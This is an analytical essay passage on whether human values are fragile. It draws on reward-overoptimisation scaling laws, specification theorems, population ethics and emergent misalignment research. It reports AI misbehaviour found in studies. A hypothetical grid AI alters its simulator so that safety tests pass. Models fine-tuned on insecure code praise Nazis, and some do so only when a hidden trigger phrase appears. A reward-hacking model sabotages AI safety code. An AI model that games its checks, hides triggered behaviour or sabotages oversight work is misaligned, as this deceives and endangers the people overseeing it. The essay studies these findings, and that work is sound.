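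Independent, light-tailed errors cannot explain why the gold score falls, because with such errors it would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to a bell curve, though they could not search all possible texts. They favor the explanation that errors and quality are not independent, so whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make the answer worse.

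Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

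$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

This fitted their data closely, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the safe amount and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the effect of a missing attribute in practice, using a case from legal reasoning. The proxy rewarded surface features of legal writing and did not penalize refusing to commit to an answer. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and it avoided reaching conclusions. The proxy score rose on the 84 held-out examples, but the quality of the answers did not.

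These failures don't look much like a universe of paperclips. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models that exploit their rewards rarely collapse completely, and instead learn to look good to their evaluators. The experiments support the claim that too much optimisation of an imperfect proxy reduces true value, but the outputs were pieces of text, and the systems stayed fairly close to where they had started. We can't extrapolate from these curves to an agent that could rearrange a planet.

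### How much a safe goal would have to specify

An agent can fall short of the best possible result without making things worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes these cases using two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly below the baseline. A catastrophe takes it much of the way down to the orthogonal value, destroying value that came from past human effort or from humans having evolved to suit their planet. An agent that set out to do harm could push the world below even the orthogonal value.

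In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to avoid such a result when the agent's goal depends only on outcomes. One of their examples is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid this trick but could not list every possible trick in advance.

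The theorem puts a lower bound on the information that the goal must contain:

$$\text{bits required} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\times D$$

Here $p$ is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. $D$ is larger when safe outcomes are harder to find by chance. The agent needs to know about many safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

Suppose optimising an arbitrary goal would yield 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is safe, and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the goal must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers already train language models on far more text than that. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes, which no one could supply. Their practical conclusion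 depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

The result also depends on how far values generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human values are plainly not like this, because someone who learns that I dislike blackouts in March can guess what I think of blackouts in April. In a second version of the theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues expect the required information to remain enormous. But the theorem assumes that human values divide into a vast number of unrelated groups, which is close to what the fragility thesis was supposed to establish.

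### Would anyone optimise that hard?

The damage in these models usually comes from optimising an incomplete goal too far. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however little the designer can communicate, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Whether real agents would cause this damage therefore depends largely on whether they would optimise to extremes.

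Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander to illustrate how similar values diverge only at the extremes. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the map. Someone travelling only within the city need not care which train they are on. Carlsmith also describes an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what these words mean. It is far from obvious how powerful this AI would have to be before its behaviour became unrecognisable.

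The usual reply is that a superintelligence with any goals will optimise to an extreme because it can, but Carlsmith thinks this assumes a lot. The paperclip maximiser has a single goal, cares equally about all times and places, and wants the billionth paperclip as much as the first. Another agent might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%.

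Such an agent has a strong reason to accept a compromise if taking everything would be risky. But if nobody can resist, even 1% is worth taking. Most agents also want more than one thing, and once some of their wants are satisfied, the remaining resources go to those that aren't. A dictator can use only so many palaces, so what he does with the rest of a galaxy depends on what he wants without limit, which might be other people's happiness, his own glory or the triumph of a creed.

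In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a way for an agent to try less hard, the quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. In the example with three answers, choosing from the top half by proxy score gives an average quality of 0.88, choosing from the top tenth gives 0.80, and taking the maximum gives 0.40. But it is hard to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold score, and for human values we have only a proxy that keeps going up.

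Carlsmith also raises the puzzle of why an agent would hold back from optimising, since a less optimised future is worse by the agent's own standards. An agent that suspects its goal is incomplete has a good reason, because optimisation starts to do harm sooner when the goal is less accurate. A ruler who feels certain of his values will see no reason to hold back. If he has an obedient superintelligence, he doesn't need to be a fanatic himself, because he can give an order and let the machine carry it out as thoroughly as it can.

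Values that are not about outcomes could restrain a powerful person. Someone who refuses to kill, coerce or break promises, however good the results would be, rules out many routes to extreme futures before comparing the rest. Such rules have gaps, since a ban on killing does not forbid neglect, and a ruler who harmed nobody could still fill empty galaxies with something worthless. They also rule out some good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues point out that an AI trained to imitate human actions avoids the danger of outcome-based goals but loses much of the hoped-for benefit of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases nobody knows how to cure. Most current systems fall between pure imitation and pursuing outcomes. Developers train them partly on outcomes and then freeze them, so they do not explicitly maximise anything in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would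 behave as if it did.

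## What trained AI systems show about learning human values

The theorems about incomplete goals assume that a designer lists some of the things people care about and omits others. Developers of modern AI systems instead train a neural network on an enormous number of examples, adjusting it gradually until its output resembles the examples. The trained network will surely get human values somewhat wrong, but perhaps not by leaving one out altogether.

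### Faces and noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares values with faces. Human faces are arguably fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal, yet systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace reproduced eight images from a website of computer-generated faces without picking the best, and reported that almost none of the faces on the site are visibly misshapen. She suggests that an adult who writes down human values from memory and leaves out boredom is making the same kind of mistake as a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. She guesses that writing down values this way was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept believing value was fragile after the methods changed.

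Grace's argument depends on how far a system's values end up from the ones its developers intended. If the distance comes from having too few examples, more data should reduce it. A worse possibility is that a system understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to act on its own values, which could be almost anything. Grace thinks the distance may well be very small if developers avoid this second problem. But generated faces aren't evidence about whether they will avoid it, because a face generator has nothing to gain by pretending.

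Grace also asks what a disastrous near miss would look like, and whether a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy, would really be a catastrophe when spread across the cosmos. One candidate from the mathematics is an agent without diminishing returns, which may give nothing to a good that it undervalues by a tenth. But this result comes from how the agent uses its values, and it would apply equally to an agent that had learned them from excellent data.

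Soares replied to Grace that he would take notice when the most face-like image a system can find looks human. The faces on such websites come from two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell these pictures from photographs. The generator learns to make typical faces, which is a different task from finding, among all possible pictures, the one the discriminator rates as most face-like. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. An agent that looks for the highest-scoring future is doing something much more like this search than like drawing a typical face.

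But an agent may not have to use its values this way. Someone who wants a good friend doesn't look for whatever most strongly triggers the feeling of having one, and would try to avoid a swindler skilled at triggering it. A machine could also generate plans that people might make and choose a good one, which would keep it close to familiar cases. But it might then miss excellent plans that nobody has tried.

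People can also recognise a bad face immediately, but a bad plan for the future can look very good to everyone who checks it. An AI trained on their approval would then learn their mistakes. So Grace's comparison is good evidence that learned values wouldn't omit something as basic as a nose is to a face, but much weaker evidence that those values would remain reliable when an AI searches for extreme outcomes.

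### Knowing what people value

Language models provide a more direct test, because anyone can ask them moral questions. Matthew Barnett used them in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) to challenge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He focused on what MIRI called the value identification problem. To solve it, designers need a function that they can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that understands human values may not provide one, because it could lie or keep quiet.

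Barnett claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was well on the way to solving this problem about as well as an ordinary person could. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He contrasted this with an old essay by Yudkowsky in which a genie, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used a similar story in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and blamed the flood first on the broom's goal, which left out everything else Mickey cared about.

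According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never doubted a superintelligence would know what people value, and that the hard part was making it care about those values. Soares had written that most of the alignment problem lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal.

Barnett agreed that they had never expected machines to lack this understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He argued that they had described two hard problems, specifying the values and getting a machine to pursue them, and that the first now looked easier than they had said. He seems to be right about this. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI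 to become so good with language so early.

Soares also objected that matching the moral judgements of an ordinary person today is easier than matching what people would conclude after long thought. He argued that small flaws in a model of how humans reason about ethics could grow into large differences in its final aims. Barnett thought this raised the standard unfairly, because Yudkowsky had written about the judgements "you would make", which a person's brain already contains. But if Soares is right about the flaws, the worry also applies to people, because two humans reason about ethics in subtly different ways and their differences might grow too.

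MIRI's *The Problem*, a later statement of the institute's position, separates outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers neither solved but treats inner alignment as more fundamental, because an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. MIRI expects training to leave machines with proxies for the intended goals, just as natural selection left people with a taste for sweet food instead of a wish to spread their genes. It expects those proxies to fail as the machines become more intelligent.

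People, too, can know what others want without caring about it. A tyrant with an obedient AI could ask it what would make his subjects' lives go well, get an excellent answer and ignore it. Better moral knowledge would make a benevolent ruler less likely to overlook something important, but it would do very little to reduce the danger from an indifferent one.

### Emergent misalignment

If knowledge isn't the main difficulty, the important question is how training shapes a system's dispositions. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes one fear, that current methods produce strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards during training. These drives would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Nobody can inspect a model's motives directly, but researchers can train it to behave badly in one narrow area and see what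 else changes.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code containing a security hole without mentioning it. The examples had nothing to do with politics, violence or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Some answers recommended enslaving humans or praised leading Nazis.

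The table gives the share of such answers to eight selected questions. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, supplied as ordinary help | About 20% |
| Secure code for the same kinds of request | 0% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Close to 0% |
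| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | About 50% with the trigger, under 0.1% without it |

The control with the security class is the most informative. The assistant's code was the same as in the main experiment, but the user had asked for insecure code for an innocent reason. So the security holes alone cannot have caused the broad change. It mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it. The last row matters in practice because a tester who didn't know the trigger phrase would have concluded that the model was safe.

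The researchers chose the eight questions behind the main result partly because they produced striking answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was usually weaker in the open models they tested, although the version *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

Later experiments made the effect easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In a larger model, the researchers could cause it by adjusting one of the model's many tables of weights, using a change that two lists of numbers fully describe.

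In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues looked for what these models had in common. They found a pattern in one model's internal activity that accompanied its misaligned answers, and removing it suppressed most of them. Removing the same pattern also suppressed misaligned answers in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced much of the effect to internal features that are normally active when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. It also found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could reverse the misalignment.

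All these models learned from bad examples that researchers had written or selected. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) used training closer to Anthropic's ordinary development process. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

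### One value or all of them

None of these models resembles the minds in Yudkowsky's thought experiments, which keep nearly all human values but lack one. The model trained to deceive programmers with insecure code became less honest, less kind and less respectful of human life, whereas a model that had lost only its concern for secure code would have behaved well otherwise. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing how various characters talk and behave, and that the training made it act more like a character who would deceive programmers. It may be easier for training to strengthen a bad character the model has already learned than to create an otherwise decent assistant with one unusual flaw.

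If a system learns human values as a package, it is less likely to lose one of them unnoticed, and a few hundred good examples may repair several at once. But a small amount of bad training can also damage all of them. Whether the amount is small again depends on how we measure it. Six thousand examples are very few compared with the text a language model learns from, but deceiving people who ask for help is a serious moral failing, so perhaps we shouldn't be surprised that a system trained to do it isn't kind in other respects.

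The misaligned models also failed in a different way from a paperclip maximiser, which is indifferent to people. They produced fantasies of domination and cruelty familiar from films and history books. A powerful agent with aims like these could create a terrible future, whereas Yudkowsky expected an empty one. But it is much too early to attribute such aims to the models, because a system that praises tyrants in one answer out of five and behaves normally in the other four is not consistently pursuing tyranny.

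### Whether models have stable values

Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure consistency of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They described about 500 possible events and asked language models again and again which of two they preferred. If a model's choices reflect an underlying scale of value with some random variation, then the probability that it prefers event $x$ to event $y$ should be

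$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an event's average value to the model, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ on average and each has a variance of a half, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger and more capable models fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The developers would not have wanted some of the fitted values. Some models' choices implied that lives in certain countries were worth more than lives in others, or that the model's own existence was worth more than some people's wellbeing.

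Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) were more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which examined attempts to measure which cultures' values language models share. They found that changes in a question's presentation that should have made no difference could change the values a model appeared to hold. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues was also a poor guide to its agreement on others.

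The two findings are compatible, partly because the methods differ. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. This removes one source of inconsistency from the results. A model may well have a stable tendency even if its answers vary, but an agent has to act on particular occasions, and on any one of them the wording might matter more than the tendency.

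Greater coherence would not necessarily reassure people who worry about fragility, either. An incoherent agent is hard to rely on, but it is also unlikely to push the world far in one direction. If models become more coherent as they become more capable, they will be more like the maximisers in the theorems, and any error in their values will have more effect.

A scale fitted to 500 short descriptions ranks familiar events such as winning money or saving lives. The fragility thesis depends on which future would rank highest among all those that mature technology makes possible, and two scales that rank all 500 events the same way could still put completely different futures at the top. None of the systems in these experiments had the power to create such a future, and most of them only wrote text. Their developers could also switch them off or retrain them when the answers were bad, which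 the thesis assumes nobody will be able to do.

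## How much value a near miss loses

An AI system that learned its values from human writing might get them only roughly right, and so might a well-meaning ruler. How much value their mistakes would lose depends on how quickly value falls as a future departs from the best one. This is an ethical question, so experiments on language models cannot settle it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of the futures we might get would achieve even half of the achievable value.

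### Measuring value with gambles

The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future, and scores in between come from comparing gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if an even gamble between X and extinction is as good as getting Y for certain. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though the second gain crosses the 0.5 threshold for a mostly-great future.

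A moral view fits this scale only if it can rank any two gambles and its rankings are consistent in the way John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern required of rational preferences. The view can still hold that things other than consequences matter. For example, someone could think that a gamble with humanity's survival was the better prospect and still think it wrong to impose that gamble on other people. But the scale excludes the view that some futures can't be compared, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that excluding it is a substantive assumption.

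Both ends of the scale are somewhat imprecise. In the comments below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, a reader pointed out that extinction could mean a violent end, which is worse than nothing, or a gentle decline over a million years, which would contain a great deal of good. One of the essay's authors agreed that they should have specified near-term extinction. The top of the scale was also questioned, because a best feasible future is only at the 99.99th percentile. If the few futures beyond that point are vastly better, a score of 1 isn't close to the best.

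### What could be wrong with a happy world

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a common-sense utopia could contain a moral error serious enough to lose most of the available value, and that its inhabitants might never notice the error. The example is meant to be a hard case for their view, because anyone who thinks that abundance and freedom are enough would call this future mostly great.

One possible error is choosing the wrong population size, because a choice that nearly maximises value on one moral view could be a catastrophe on another. Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units, or ten trillion people whose lives are each worth 2. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is twice as good. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall.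 With a threshold of 5, the smaller population scores 9.5 trillion and the larger one minus 30 trillion, which is worse than extinction.

Digital minds raise similar problems, because they may come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own digital minds as they now own software, the minds' lives might be much worse than they could have been, and some philosophers would object to the ownership even if the minds liked their work. Giving them full political rights isn't obviously safe either, because they could multiply so quickly that they would soon outvote everyone else. That would be a grave loss if human values are distinctively important.

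Then someone has to decide who gets the rest of the universe. Under a first come, first served rule, the people most willing and able to grab it would get it. Dividing it equally would give galaxies to people who have no use for them or would use them harmfully. Some environmentalists would want nearly all of it left as a nature reserve, which others would see as an enormous waste.

A society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might fill space with copies of one excellent life, which would be a disaster if diversity matters. Or it might be impatient. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit 350 years away counts for less than a thousandth of the same benefit today, so a society that discounted the future this way would use up resources that could have done far more good later.

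History makes this less fanciful. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or rigid castes, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is a moral catastrophe too, mainly because of factory farming. They add that a conservative, a socialist, an opponent of abortion and an environmentalist would all agree that the modern world has gone badly wrong, but would disagree about how.

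That is good evidence that a society can make a serious moral mistake without knowing it. It's weaker evidence about how much value such a mistake loses, since a society could lose "a significant fraction" of the possible value and still keep most of it. The larger losses in the list mostly come from judging a future designed for one theory by a pure form of a rival theory. Someone who thinks pleasure, knowledge and friendship all count for something would see a smaller loss in each case.

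### Multiplying the factors

If a future's value is a product of scores between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of novelty, contact with reality and consciousness, modest flaws can combine into a large loss. A future that scores 0.8 on each of five factors is worth about 0.33, and one that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors is worth about 0.11.

A single bad score does even more damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

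They also consider the case where each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With $N$ factors, the average score stays at one half, but the expected value of the future is $2^{-N}$, which is about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Fewer than one future in sixty is worth at least 0.24.

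The expected value depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If five independent factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 0, all five are 1 once in 32 times, so the expected value of their product is 1/32. If all five always match, it is 1/2, even though each factor's odds are the same.

Some factors are probably correlated because they have common causes. A society that listens to criticism and argues honestly would be more likely to be right about both the treatment of digital minds and population ethics, and a vain or careless ruler might get both wrong. Experiments where narrow training in deception made a model worse in many other ways also suggest that values can be linked. Still, a person can be wise about one question and badly wrong about another, as were many thoughtful people in the past who cared about justice but owned slaves.

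It is harder to say whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a human life. Someone whose work, friendships and finances are all going well, but who has chronic pain or severe depression, may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the most fortunate. This is consistent with multiplying the factors, but also with adding them and giving pain a large weight. If the factors multiply, pain should take away a fixed share of whatever else is good in a life, so a happy person should lose more to it than a lonely one. That is sometimes plausible, since a migraine can spoil a concert. But good friends can also make pain easier to bear, in which case pain does less harm to someone who has them.

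Consciousness is the best candidate for a value that multiplies all the others, since many people think nothing else has value without it. Diversity seems more likely to add to the total. A universe of identical happy people seems worse than a varied one, but most people wouldn't call it worthless.

There is also no natural way to count the factors. If freedom scores 0.8 and we split it into political and personal freedom, each also scoring 0.8, freedom's contribution falls to 0.64 although nothing in the world has changed. Both parts would have to score about 0.89 to keep the total the same. So the figures for five and ten factors show how multiplication behaves, but we can't use them to estimate how good the future will be until someone has a principled way to count factors.

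The number of factors matters in practice. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argued that if value depends on a great many factors, improving a few of them is hardly worthwhile. The future might go from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth, which would still be an almost total failure. The worlds that deserve attention would then be those where the factors tend to go right together and the main danger is a disruption such as a permanent and capricious dictatorship. One of the essay's authors replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five.

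The model also assumes that each factor has one score for the whole future. But if half the galaxies contain flourishing people and the other half contain machines that feel nothing, the value is about one half, not zero. Multiplying the factors makes sense within each society, but the values of separate societies should be added, so value is most fragile when one set of decisions applies everywhere.

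### Fussy and easygoing views

In addition to their argument from the product, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how easy it would be to reach a mostly-great future under each of several types of moral theory. To set aside whether people would aim at a narrow target, they consider all the ways the future could go if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than today to bring about whatever is best. They call a theory fussy if mostly-great futures make up less than about 1% of these, and more easygoing the larger that share is.

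They start with views on which value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, so that two equally good galaxies are twice as good as one. On such views a small paradise is a failure. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. (They set aside theories on which value grows faster than resources, partly because these would favour large risks of extinction for the sake of settling space slightly sooner.)

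The value of a future depends on how well a civilisation uses the galaxies, as well as on how many it uses. A civilisation that used 60% of the available resources at 60% of the best possible efficiency would achieve only 36% of the best possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that typical efficiency would be far lower, because the best uses of resources would be many times better than nearly all others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and the intensity of experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

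*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper from Forethought, weighs this evidence against research on perception. The felt intensity of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly, which would make extreme peaks less likely. But logarithmic growth and extreme peaks could both exist, since two ice creams might be only slightly better than one, and holding a newborn child might still be better by orders of magnitude. Humans also faced no evolutionary pressure to develop the highest joys a mind could have. The paper recommends agnosticism, which seems right because the evidence for extreme peaks is a few memoirs and a survey about remembered experiences.

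Other theories put an upper limit on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these are still fussy, although they should be more forgiving because a civilisation that is wasteful, or gets things right only in some places, can make up for it by being large.

A limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. For example, if $w$ is the amount of good in the universe, counted in common-sense utopias, the universe's value could be $w/(1+w)$, which can never exceed 1. If humanity is alone, the first utopia adds 0.5 and the second adds only 0.17. But if alien civilisations have already created a million utopias elsewhere, our first and second each add about a trillionth. The curve is almost a straight line at that point, so humanity should again want every galaxy it can get.

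A theory can avoid this by limiting the difference that humanity makes and ignoring the aliens. It then needs a rule for combining good and bad things. It can limit each separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or subtract first and limit the result. The table uses the same formula as before and counts in star systems, of which about $10^{22}$ are accessible. A good system contains a common-sense utopia, and a bad system contains an equal amount of something bad.

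| Good star systems | Bad star systems | Value if limited separately | Value if limited together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $10^{22}$ | 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| A trillion | A trillion | 0 | 0 |
| A trillion and one | A trillion | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On the separate method, one bad star system among ten thousand billion billion good ones halves the value of the universe. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent. If misery has no lower limit, as Moorhouse and MacAskill find plausible, the result is even more extreme. On such a view, a future doesn't need very much good in it to be great, but almost nothing bad can ever happen.

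The joint method makes mostly-great futures easy to reach, but it has an odd consequence. Adding one pleasant star system to a vast, evenly balanced mixture of bliss and horror turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one (see the last two rows of the table). The method can also favour extinction. If one star system of happy people gets close to the upper limit on value, while misery can keep growing across all $10^{22}$ star systems, then according to *Beyond Existential Risk* humanity's survival is bad in expectation once the chance that the whole universe becomes a hell exceeds about one in $10^{22}$.

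Some of these results depend on the unit used to count good and bad. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that the separate method needs such a unit, and that it is hard to say whether this should be a moment, a life or a galaxy. A galaxy full of people whose lives are wonderful apart from the occasional toothache contains an immense quantity of bad if we count by moments, but none if we count by lives. Until the theory specifies a unit, its requirement of near-perfection is undefined.

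The same reader proposed valuing a population by multiplying its average wellbeing by a function of its size that gradually levels off. The idea goes back to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. Adding one more happy star system to a huge mixed population then barely changes its value, so the tipping problem disappears. One of the essay's authors agreed, but replied that the proposal keeps other drawbacks of bounded views. It still requires leaving the aliens out, and it would probably make early extinction look attractive. It also makes the right decision today depend on how well distant or long-dead people fared.

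Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are "a narrow slice" of the possibilities and unlikely to be true. The objections to each easygoing theory are serious, but the narrowness of the slice shouldn't count for much. Philosophers can write down any number of formulas, and the number that are fussy is weak evidence about which is true. Linear views also have an ugly consequence. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the tipping problem could reasonably keep an easygoing view.

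### Being unsure which view is right

Most people who think about these theories are unsure which is right, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also work out what a mixture of them would imply. They give equal weight to three utilitarian views, scoring extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 |
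| Limits above and below | 0.8 | −1 |
| Limit above only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

The most obvious way to handle the uncertainty is to take the average, which gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.53. That would make it mostly great, which is a fairly easygoing result.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes, without justification, that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Since the 1920s, astronomers have learned that the reachable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who kept fixing the best future at 1 would have had to cut the weight of each person on the unbounded view by the same factor, only because the universe turned out to have more room. They prefer methods that give every view the same overall spread of values, or that compare the views in pairs on the questions where they agree.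 Both methods give the unbounded view, which is fussy, more influence over choices among good futures.

The choice of method can reverse a decision. The paper compares a cautious plan with a bold one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future, simple averaging gives the cautious plan 0.53 and the bold plan about −333. Equalising the spread makes the plans nearly level, with the cautious one slightly ahead. On the pairwise method, the bold plan wins easily.

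They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusion from them. This is a problem for someone with great power, since two honest advisers with the same moral doubts could recommend opposite plans just because they scaled the theories differently.

### Why the safe utopia looks better

Ordinary judgement clearly supports the easygoing view. Even the authors have a strong intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, though they think this intuition is mistaken.

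*Beyond Existential Risk* reports informal polls in which people generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of dying may explain this, so the paper suggests a choice in which nobody dies. One option is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The other is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience any mind could have, and otherwise ten years that feel neither good nor bad. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, or at least hesitate. That suggests we don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than our own best, though perhaps we can't imagine it.

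But people may refuse such gambles for different reasons. One person thinks a universe of happy galaxies would be only slightly better than one happy planet. Another thinks it would be billions of times better, but that nobody should risk a good world for a small chance of it, and that the outcome itself is worse if it depended on chance. This scale defines amounts of value entirely by how people rank gambles, so if both people rank the safe utopia above the gamble, both count as seeing little extra value in the galaxies.

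The authors explain the mistaken intuition by comparing it to how people think about their own lives. People believe that life would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, and once they have it they want something else. A society that reached common-sense utopia might likewise see how much better things could still be. But getting used to a good thing, such as health, doesn't make it less good.

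The worry that small fractions make pleasant worlds sound barren is most serious on a linear view. In a universe with $10^{22}$ stars, a common-sense utopia around one star gets the same score, to twenty decimal places, as a universe of paperclips, even though all it lost might be stars that nobody visited.

### Near-best, nearly worthless or in between

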